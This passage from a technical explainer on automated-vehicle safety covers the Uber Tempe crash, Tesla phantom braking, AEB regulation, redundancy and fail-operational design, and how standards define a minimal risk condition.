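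Besides the one-second delay, Uber's system had a limit on how quickly braking could build up. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and had a little over 20 metres to go. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking instantly at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph. With the limit, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left, so the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay.

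The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action could be reasonable in a developmental system, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when braking could soften an impact but not prevent it.

The Volvo's factory AEB could have been a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The AEB came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, so it did not have to stop.

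Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the company's stated speed range for pedestrian braking ended at 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

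Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn. It could have checked on operators with the camera inside the car, but rarely did, and NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

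Uber then removed the delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and let the software brake to soften an impact. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and the Volvo AEB stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

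### Braking for nothing

A vehicle can also make the opposite error and brake when it doesn't need to. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla cars that slowed suddenly while using cruise control or the company's other driver-assistance features. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) recorded 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Many owners feared being hit from behind on a freeway, according to WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*.

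NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 in total without duplicates, which is about 37 for every 1,000 cars. Tesla had about 22 times as many reports as the agency, so complaints to a regulator can greatly understate how often cars brake needlessly. None of the reports involved a crash or an injury.

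Drivers typically said that the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, a deceleration of anywhere from 1.5 m/s² (gentle braking) to 9 m/s² (an emergency stop). They saw no vehicle ahead to explain it, and many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. In a complaint analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example when a truck was approaching from the other direction.

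Tesla had switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with that change. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking. Incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain because complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity about the problem.

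NHTSA closed the case partly because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it did not mean no defect exists. The record is less reassuring for driverless cars, because Tesla drivers typically cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in an empty car. The agency treats these slowdowns as separate from AEB, so the figures do not measure how often AEB brakes unnecessarily. They also leave out the distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per mile for either.

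Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. The NTSB counted 33 in which another vehicle hit the test car, 25 of them from behind. The high share of rear-end collisions does not show that needless braking caused them, since people also drive into cars waiting at red lights. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know how each car had braked in the seconds before it was hit. To judge whether 25 was a large number, they would also need the fleet's mileage and the rate at which cars with human drivers are hit from behind on the same roads.

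### The US rule on automatic braking

The US rule on AEB, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, tests for both missed and needless braking, but much more thoroughly for missed braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires all new light vehicles to have a system that brakes for a vehicle ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. The car that meets a dark shape on the motorway is travelling too fast for the pedestrian requirement to apply, so the rule would not require it to brake even if the shape were a person.

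Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact with the test target at up to 10 km/h, and to pass cars that succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests. It does not prescribe when the brakes must come on, so carmakers can choose the timing as long as the car avoids contact. That gives them a reason to make cars brake early, which makes the tests for false alarms important.

4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes these two tests. One uses a flat steel plate in the car's path, of the kind that covers a trench in the road, and the other uses two stationary vehicles outside its path. Both are sensible, but neither reproduces the shadows or oncoming trucks in the Tesla complaints. A few successful runs also can't show that false alarms are rare, since even 100 runs without one would be compatible with a false alarm in about 3% of such encounters.

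Cars have quickly become better at avoiding the other error, failing to brake in time. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested cars approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, the share that avoided it on every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. NHTSA cited this as evidence that carmakers could meet the standard by September 2029. Two years later it was less confident, reporting that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, press release, 24 November 2026).

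Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal. It would move the deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days from its official publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. An industry lawsuit against the rule has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

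Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and carmakers had more than five years to comply. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers have met a voluntary commitment to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But a car with AEB can still fail the new tests, so the wide use of AEB doesn't show whether the 2029 deadline is realistic.

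Delaying the rule also delays its safety benefits. Harris and colleagues cite NHTSA's original estimate that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year. Any harm from false alarms has to be weighed against those benefits, and NHTSA is now asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

### Slowing before the car is sure

A car can slow gently on weak evidence and save hard braking for strong evidence. In the threshold formula, each response has its own threshold. With the earlier illustrative losses of 1 for a needless hard stop and 99 for a miss, the threshold for hard braking is 1%. If slowing gently causes a loss of 0.05 when it is needless and prevents half the loss from a miss, its threshold is about 0.1%.

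The Tempe data show how much moderate braking under uncertainty could achieve. By 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away, the software had reclassified the object several times in about a second. A designer could have programmed the car to slow down for that reason alone. Braking at 3 m/s² from that point would have cut the car's speed on arrival to about 22 mph and given the woman an extra 0.6 seconds to walk clear. The same braking from 3.9 seconds before impact would have stopped the car about 7 metres short of her, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. If the object had turned out to be harmless, one second of such braking would have slowed the car by only about 7 mph.

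Slowing early also causes false alarms, and far more of them. At a threshold of 0.1%, a car that slows for a borderline object will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Each slowdown may be harmless, but together they hold up traffic, and the Tesla complaints suggest that people find even crash-free slowdowns alarming. The car therefore needs to slow very gently at first and stop slowing as soon as its sensors rule out a hazard. It also has to monitor the vehicles behind it, since a lorry only 5 metres back may be too close to avoid a collision even if the car brakes at 3 m/s².

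Slowing gently also doesn't help when a hazard appears at very short range, because only hard braking can reduce speed much in the time left. Uber's software included a gradual slowdown, but only as the last step, when the woman was 0.2 seconds away.

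## Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A car can brake gently, brake hard or swerve only if its brakes, steering and computer still work. A fault can remove some of these options at the moment the car needs a default action. How many remain depends on which components its designers duplicated.

| Default after a fault | What must still work |
|---|---|
| Coast to a halt | Nothing |
| Brake in a straight line | Brakes and their power supply |
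| Brake while staying in the lane | Brakes, steering, power, and a computer that knows where the lane goes |
| Pull over onto the shoulder | The same parts, and sensors that cover the side and rear |
| Drive to the next exit | Almost everything that normal driving needs, for several minutes |

Coasting is a poor default for a fast vehicle. If drag slows a car by 0.5 m/s², it rolls about 770 metres from 100 km/h before it stops, with nobody steering.

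Braking in a straight line is better, but it does not account for the car's surroundings. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They judged straight-line braking unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. They argue that minimising risk requires some assessment of the surroundings, and they want such cars to carry a separate system to stop them after the connection fails.

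### Cutting the power or keeping it on

Factory machines have a simpler version of this problem. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the machine's power.

- **Category 0:** the machine loses power at once, and then coasts or stops on mechanical brakes.
- **Category 1:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and only then lose power.
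- **Category 2:** the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power, so they can hold it in position.

An emergency stop, which a person triggers, must be category 0 or 1. Industrial robots can also have an automatic *protective stop* of category 2 if a safety function monitors whether the robot stays still.

A category 0 stop works even when the control electronics have failed, but it may take longer than braking with the motor. A heavy saw blade can spin for a minute after losing power, though its motor could brake it in a few seconds. Robots that need power to stay upright or hold a load can also fall or drop the load in a category 0 stop unless mechanical brakes engage.

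Categories 1 and 2 need some parts to keep working during the stop, and category 2 needs them to work afterwards too. A driverless car on a motorway needs at least the equivalent of category 1, so it cannot simply switch itself off when something breaks.

### One steering fault, four outcomes

Engineers use "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" inconsistently, so Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues proposed stricter definitions in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. The definitions depend on whether the system can stay safe after a fault, whether it still does its job, and whether it does so as well as before.

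A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its job at full performance. A *fail-degraded* system keeps doing its job, but less well, like a combustion engine that runs at reduced power so the driver can get home. A *fail-safe* system stops doing its job and enters a defined safe condition. A system that cannot stay safe is *fail-unsafe*.

One example is a steer-by-wire system, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, push the steering rack from side to side. If a winding in motor A breaks, its controller measures less current than the motor should draw for the requested torque. The controller then disconnects motor A so that it turns freely and does not resist motor B.

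Motor A has now failed safe, because it produces no torque and does no harm. If motor B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only 60% of that force, the steering is fail-degraded, meaning the car can still steer while moving but may be unable to turn its wheels at a standstill, when the tyres resist most.

If a driverless car has only one steering motor and that motor fails, the car cannot steer, which is fail-unsafe on a fast road. The same fault in ordinary power steering is fail-safe because the driver can still turn the wheels by hand, with more effort. Removing the driver can therefore make an acceptable design dangerous, even if every part is as reliable as before.

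Labels such as "fail-operational" apply to particular faults. Steering with two full-strength motors is fail-operational when one motor fails and fail-unsafe when both do. Stolte and colleagues note that the car industry regularly assumes only one fault at a time, and that even one combination of faults not covered by the design invalidates a label for the whole system. Calling a car "fail-operational" therefore means little without a list of the faults covered.

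The car with one dead motor still steers perfectly well, but it shouldn't keep driving indefinitely because it has no backup left. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020) adds to its definition of fail-operational that safety may require a limit on how long the fault persists.

### How quickly the backup must take over

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Detecting the fault and bringing the car back under control must together take less time than this interval.

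Suppose motor A fails in a worse way than going dead, and accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s². If the car is 0.9 metres from the edge of its lane, it reaches the edge in about 0.77 seconds. Motor B must take over sooner than that, because it also has to stop the sideways drift. If it can steer back equally hard, it has about 0.55 seconds.

If the controller checks the motor every 0.01 seconds and waits for three bad readings in a row, it detects a fault in about 0.03 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to switch motors. A person could not reliably notice and correct the fault in half a second, so the backup has to be automatic.

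The interval depends on where the car is and what it is doing. It is shorter in a narrower lane. A complete brake failure may have no effect until the car next needs to stop, which gives the monitoring software more time to find the fault, provided it can test the brake without using it.

### Comparing two channels, or voting among three

A *channel* is a set of parts that can do a job by itself, such as a motor with its own controller and power supply. Comparing two channels can show that one is wrong, but not which one. If two computers calculate different steering angles and there is no other way to tell which is right, the only cautious response is to shut both down. Shutting both down suits a machine that is safe when it stops, but it leaves a moving car without steering.

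With three channels, the system can follow the two that agree and ignore the third. It then has two channels left, and if those disagree, it can't determine which one is wrong. A common alternative uses four computers in two pairs. If the computers in one pair disagree, that pair stops sending output and the other pair takes over.

Other evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement between two channels. In its safety report, Waymo (2020) describes two inertial measurement systems that track the car's movement and check each other, and either can take over from the other. They also use satellite positioning, wheel speeds and laser measurements, any of which could help show which system is wrong.

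Detecting faults involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as detecting pedestrians. Even two healthy sensors give slightly different readings, so engineers must decide how large a difference counts as a fault. If the limit is too low, healthy cars will stop for no reason, but if it is too high, the system may use up much of the fault-tolerant time interval before responding to a real fault.

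### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a car has two channels for a vital function, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. After one has failed, the chance that the other fails is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ during a 10-second stop (10⁻⁵ × 10/3,600) and about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ during a 10-minute drive to an exit.

The longer drive is 60 times as likely to include a second failure, but the chance is still only about one in 600,000. If stopping in a motorway lane carried even a one in 100,000 chance of an equally serious crash, the car should drive to the exit. The main benefit of redundancy for choosing a default is that it gives the car time to reach a better stopping place.

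These figures assume that the channels fail independently, but a single cause can disable both, such as water in a shared connector or a faulty software update sent to both computers. If 5% of a channel's failures disable both at once, the car loses both channels at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. It then has no working channel to perform a fallback of any length.

The table applies these rates to an imaginary fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day.

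| Event | Rate per hour | How often in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel with no backup fails | 10⁻⁵ | Every 3 days |
| Either of two channels fails | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Every 1.4 days |
| Both fail at once from a common cause | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Every 8 weeks |
| One fails, then the other fails independently during a 10-minute drive | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Every 2,300 years |
| One fails, then the other fails independently during a 10-second stop | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | Every 137,000 years |

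The second channel makes a total loss 20 times rarer, but it would make one hundreds of thousands of times rarer if the channels failed independently. For its most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. To bring the common-cause rate down to that level with these channels, engineers would have to cut the share of failures that have a common cause from 5% to 0.1%. A third identical channel would help little, because the same water or update could disable it too.

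The calculation also assumes that the backup works when the first channel fails. If mechanics test an otherwise unmonitored backup only every 1,000 hours of driving, the last test will on average have been 500 hours earlier, and the chance that the backup has already failed is about 0.5%. That is 3,000 times the chance that it fails during the drive to the exit. Continuous self-testing may therefore improve safety more than a more reliable backup would.

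The cause of the first failure also helps predict whether a second will follow. If motor A has worn out, motor B is probably fine. If the controller of motor A has overheated, the other controller may fail too within minutes, and the rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour no longer applies. The car should then stop at a nearer place, even a worse one. Motor B may also have to work harder alone, which makes it more likely to fail.

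One way to reduce common causes of failure is to build the channels differently. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) divides perception among radar, camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. This also makes testing more practical. Engineers would have to repeat one of the framework's scenarios two million times on a test track, which is impossible. But if each channel missed an object once in 1,000 encounters, independently of the others, at least two of the three would miss it together only about three times in a million. About 3,000 runs without a miss would be good evidence for each channel's rate. However, the channels may not fail independently. Thick fog, for example, impairs cameras and lidar together.

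### A simple controller behind a complex one

The backup can do less than the main system. In the *simplex* arrangement, a complex controller normally controls the robot while a simpler one stands by. Engineers can check the simple controller far more thoroughly, and perhaps even prove that it works. A monitor switches to it if the complex controller fails or is about to take the robot into a state that the simple controller could not make safe. Supervising a controller this way while it runs is called *runtime assurance*. Pek and Althoff's software, which keeps an emergency trajectory ready, is one example.

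The simple controller's limits determine how early the monitor must step in. Suppose this controller can only brake in a straight line at 4 m/s². At 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car needs about 29 metres to stop, compared with 19.5 metres for hard braking at 7 m/s². The monitor must therefore switch when a stationary obstacle in the car's path is 29 metres away, even if the complex controller has a good plan to brake harder or drive around it. A simpler backup is easier to verify, but the monitor will switch to it unnecessarily more often.

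Stolte and colleagues describe a similar arrangement called Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICARagil. While driving, the main system also plans an emergency path to a stopping place and a maximum speed for each point along it. Safe Halt has its own obstacle detection, which covers only the corridor along that path. If the main system fails, a selector switches to Safe Halt, which follows the path and slows or stops for anything in the way.

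This makes the backup's task much easier, because it only has to check whether its corridor is clear. But the backup depends on a path that the main system planned before failing, and can change only the car's speed along it. The selector must itself be fail-operational, because a single fault in it could make both systems useless. It chooses between them using reports of which parts are working, so if every part works but the main system has misclassified a person as a shadow, those reports won't trigger a switch.

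### Unsafe with nothing broken

That last case belongs to ISO 21448, the companion standard for systems that can be hazardous without a fault. It requires developers to look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual object, that expose a weakness in the sensors or software. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones. They can do this by improving the sensors or algorithms, restricting where the system may operate, or testing more widely for scenarios nobody had thought of.

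The definitions of fail-safe and fail-operational do not cover these cases because Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is adequate and that designers have fully considered the technology's limits. This leaves out crashes like the one in Tempe, where no part of Uber's system had broken and a duplicate computer running the same software would have made the same errors.

A backup that works differently has a better chance of catching such an error. Waymo described independent collision avoidance systems that watch the road ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond to an object. But if either system can apply the brakes, their false alarms add up. Suppose each misses 1% of hazards and brakes for one in 1,000 harmless objects, independently of the other. Together they miss 0.01% of hazards, but brake for about two in 1,000 harmless objects.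 Designers have to use the braking thresholds discussed earlier to decide whether missing fewer hazards justifies the extra false alarms.

A car can also reduce its performance when nothing is broken. ISO calls this "functional adaptation" and gives dense fog as a reason to slow down. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a Waymo filing with California's transport regulator, reports that the company's current cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens. Functional adaptation works only if the car can detect that its sensors have become less reliable, which is easier in fog than when a single object looks like something else.

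### What the makers have duplicated

Waymo's safety report describes the backup systems in an earlier fleet of Chrysler Pacifica minivans in unusual detail. Each minivan had two power sources for its critical driving systems and two braking systems, either of which could stop it. The steering had two motor systems with separate controllers and power supplies. Duplicate data lines allowed the minivan to pull over if one line or connector failed. A second computer ran continuously in the background and would bring the minivan to a safe stop if it detected that the main computer had failed.

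Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the computer in its current vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai, to two independent engines that normally work in parallel as one unit. If one half of the computer has a fault, the other takes over. This may give the car more options than the older backup, whose stated job was to stop the minivan. Waymo doesn't specify whether a car with one working half finishes its trip or pulls over. Running both halves all the time should expose many faults before the car depends on just one. However, both use the vehicle's liquid cooling system, so engineers would have to rule out common causes of failure such as a coolant leak.

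Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi that can drive in either direction. Its safety report lists redundant steering and a "fail-operational" power supply (Zoox, 2021), and a later brochure describes a battery and powertrain with no single point of failure (Zoox, 2025). According to *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (Axios, 2021), the vehicle has two batteries and two motors and can operate with only one battery or only one motor.

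The trade site EVMagz reports that after a battery or power converter fails, the robotaxi can pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors. If so, its power supply is fail-operational or fail-degraded in the strict sense, but the robotaxi as a whole is fail-safe because it ends the trip. This is a reasonable design, but a passenger who hears "fail-operational" might expect to reach their destination.

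The backups matter more in this vehicle because nobody inside can take over. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it has no brake pedal because Zoox never intends a person to drive it. NHTSA has since exempted it from parts of eight safety standards, including the one on brakes.

Driverless lorries need similar duplication. Volvo announced on Business Wire that its VNL Autonomous lorry has redundant steering, braking, communication, computing, power management, energy storage and motion management. Aurora, which supplies the automated driving system, explains that a second brake system must stop the lorry if the first fails, because there is no driver to do it. Aurora has also tested its fault detection by introducing artificial sensor faults on public roads, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Such tests are useful because real faults are too rare to provide much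 practice, but engineers can only introduce faults they have thought of.

It takes a great deal of driving to find out how often both copies of a duplicated part will fail together, which a list of such parts does not show. Zoox told Axios in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that it adds up the risks from hardware, software and operations, and that 3 million miles of driving gave it quite high confidence in its predictions. At an average of 20 mph, that is 150,000 hours. With the illustrative rates above, one duplicated system would have about three single-channel failures in that time, but only a 7% chance of a common-cause failure. The mileage can therefore test the predicted rate of single-channel failures, but it provides little evidence about the rate of common-cause failures, which matter most. At the same speed, the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo reports would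 take 10 million hours, enough to expect about five common-cause failures.

### Is it worth the cost?

Duplicate parts add weight, cost and maintenance. They also increase the total number of failures, because there are more parts to break. In the imaginary fleet, adding a second channel doubled the rate of first failures, from one every 2.8 days to one every 1.4 days. If every such failure ends the trip, passengers will have twice as many interruptions, though far fewer dangerous ones.

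Backups can also interfere with the systems they are meant to protect, which is why the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. Making the two work together would have taken more engineering and required testing the logic for switching between them.

How much hardware a car needs depends largely on what it must do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a level 4 car with eight sensors and duplicate computers, networks, power supplies, steering and brakes. When the car had to keep driving after a sensor fault, the design failed their safety check in six cases. The worst involved judging the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed. The same hardware passed when the car only had to come to a stop after losing its cameras, lidars or radars.

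Ferreira and Fallahi then looked for savings. Of the 18 parts, they could remove only the rear camera without failing the check. Their best option removed the rear lidar and moved some of its function to the front one. This cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55%, but required the car to stop after more kinds of sensor fault.

All the inputs are invented, so the 5.55% saving is not an estimate for any real car. It also leaves out the cost of interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles, which would rise if cars stopped more often, and the risk a stopped car poses to other road users. These could easily outweigh the saving. The more useful finding is that engineers cannot settle the hardware first and choose the default later, because a cheaper design may leave the car able only to stop.

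There is a strong case for duplicating the brakes, steering, power and computing in a car that drives on motorways, since losing any of them at speed could kill someone within seconds. The car has much less need to be able to finish its trip after a fault, because backup systems provide most of their safety benefit in the first few minutes, when the car needs to get out of traffic. A fail-degraded backup, which works at reduced speed, may be enough for that.

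For slow robots, spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails are cheaper than a second computer and may protect people better. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in about 0.7 metres. The brakes don't help if the robot stops on a level crossing. Its designers could duplicate its drive system so that it can clear the tracks, or choose a route that avoids them.

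## What standards mean by a minimal risk condition

A car that still has brakes, steering and a working computer after a fault can usually reach more than one stopping place. Standards and regulations call the state it should end up in a *minimal risk condition* (MRC), and the driving that takes it there a *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM). Most of them require only that the car stop and that stopping lower the risk of a crash, and they largely let the manufacturer decide where. Under these rules, the MRC doesn't have to be the least risky state the car could reach, despite its name.

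### From "minimised" to "reduced"

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring a vehicle after performing the fallback. The aim is to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". At level 3, the person ready to take over also judges whether the car needs to stop.

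A level 4 car may meet the definition by stopping in its current path, leaving the traffic lanes or driving itself back to its depot, depending on what has failed and on the conditions at the time. In one of SAE International's examples, a brake fault makes a car pull to the left, and the ADS corrects its course and continues with reduced capability until it reaches an MRC. J3016 is a voluntary vocabulary that sets no requirements, but regulators have borrowed much of its wording.

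BSI, the British standards body, has weakened its definition of a minimal risk condition (MRC) from one that required the lowest risk the vehicle could reach to one that accepts any reduction in risk. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists five versions. In January 2020, an MRC was a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it had become a stopped condition meant to "reduce" the risk of a crash, and later versions keep the word "reduce".

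In 2022 BSI widened "crash" to "collision or other loss" in the definition of a minimal risk condition. A driverless car that stops in the path of an ambulance has not crashed, so its stop can satisfy SAE International's definition. If a patient dies because the ambulance is late, that is arguably an "other loss" under BSI's wording.

BSI's definition is narrower than SAE International's in one respect, because it covers only trips that "cannot" continue. A car with one dead steering motor can continue, although it shouldn't go far. BSI probably doesn't intend such a strict reading, since one of its examples is a car that pulls over because of a minor sensor fault.

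### Why an MRC may not be a safe state

Unlike the definition of a safe state, neither definition of an MRC includes a threshold of accepted risk, and neither specifies what the risk should be lower than. The natural comparison is with continuing to drive, but for a car that has just lost its sensors, an option could be less risky than that and still be dangerous.

Suppose a driverless car loses some of its sensors on a motorway. If it carries on to its destination, it has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious crash. The chance is 1 in 1,000 if it stops in its lane, and 1 in 20,000 if it pulls onto the shoulder. A regulator has accepted 1 in 10,000 as the limit for a safe state. (All these figures are invented.)

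Stopping in the lane cuts the risk to a tenth, so it counts as a minimal risk condition under SAE International's definition and BSI's current one. It is not a safe state, because the risk is still ten times the limit. It would not have met BSI's January 2020 definition, because the car could have made the risk 20 times lower by pulling over.

If the road has no shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do. The stop then satisfies even the 2020 definition, but the car is still not in a safe state, because "minimal" risk is only the lowest risk among the available options, and all of them may be bad.

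### When the vehicle must stop, and where

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) is the international standard for the manoeuvre. It applies to light vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5 and classifies MRMs by type. It sets control requirements and tests for the two simplest types, a stop in a straight line and a stop within the lane.

The ISO standard leaves out how an automated driving system should detect a failure and decide to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO's reasons are that many events can trigger one and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard and still begin its manoeuvre too late on the road.

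UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are level 3. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* describes their scope as motorway-only driving at up to 70 mph, with lane changes possible. The system must perform an MRM if the driver does not respond to a transition demand, or if the system or vehicle fails severely.

The original 2020 version required the car to slow to a stop inside its own lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s², so a car that stopped in the middle lane complied with the regulation. This was easier to defend then because the systems could only drive at up to 60 km/h, mostly in queues where the drivers behind were also going slowly.

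*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets European Union rules for unsupervised vehicles that stay within a set area, drive a fixed route between hubs, or park themselves. The ADS must perform an MRM when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) or when a failure prevents it from driving. It must also aim to perform one after a crash, and passengers must have a way to request one.

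During the manoeuvre, the vehicle has to stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless it has a severe failure. This limit protects the traffic behind. Under the earlier assumptions, the lorry on the motorway needs a gap of about 23 metres if the car brakes from 100 km/h at 4 m/s², compared with 64 metres at 7 m/s².

"Safest possible place" is close to "minimised", the wording BSI abandoned, and stronger than anything in SAE International's definition. The regulation's own definitions are inconsistent, because it defines an MRC as a stable, stopped state that "reduces the risk of a crash" but describes the same state as "a safe condition" when defining an MRM. A car stopped in a live lane could easily fit the first description but not the second.

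The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, left both definitions unchanged but added rules for self-parking vehicles, which may drive at up to 30 km/h. These vehicles must go directly to an MRC if they recognise misuse or damage, but not if a brief positioning error only makes them appear to have left their ODD. An immediate stop suits a car park, because braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h takes less than 9 metres. The amendment also begins to lift the registration limit for self-parking vehicles. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

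According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires a level 3 ADS to perform an MRM if nobody takes over, and to be able to change lanes to do so. This rules out the cheapest design, a car that can only stop in its own lane, without prescribing one stopping place for every road. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

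Uncertainty about an object, such as the dark shape on the motorway, does not by itself trigger a minimal risk condition (MRC) in any of these texts. The MRC rules apply only if the car cannot resolve the uncertainty and cannot, or should not, continue the trip. The EU regulation separately requires the car to avoid obstacles that appear suddenly.

### The UN's "mitigated risk condition"

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a common text that countries can write into their own law. Draft UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses,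 lorries and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Both texts use the term *mitigated risk condition*, where other standards use "minimal" instead of "mitigated". In 2020, a UN working group explained that it preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions (GlobalAutoRegs, *FRAV status report*, 2020).

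GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the regulation's tables, but gives no reason. The most likely reason is accuracy, since the rules require the risk to be lowered ("mitigated") but not to be as low as possible ("minimal"). BSI made much the same change in 2020 when it replaced "minimised" with "reduce".

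The rules set out when an ADS must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes draft guidance on this point. The drafters expect the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Their examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The summary does not rank them.

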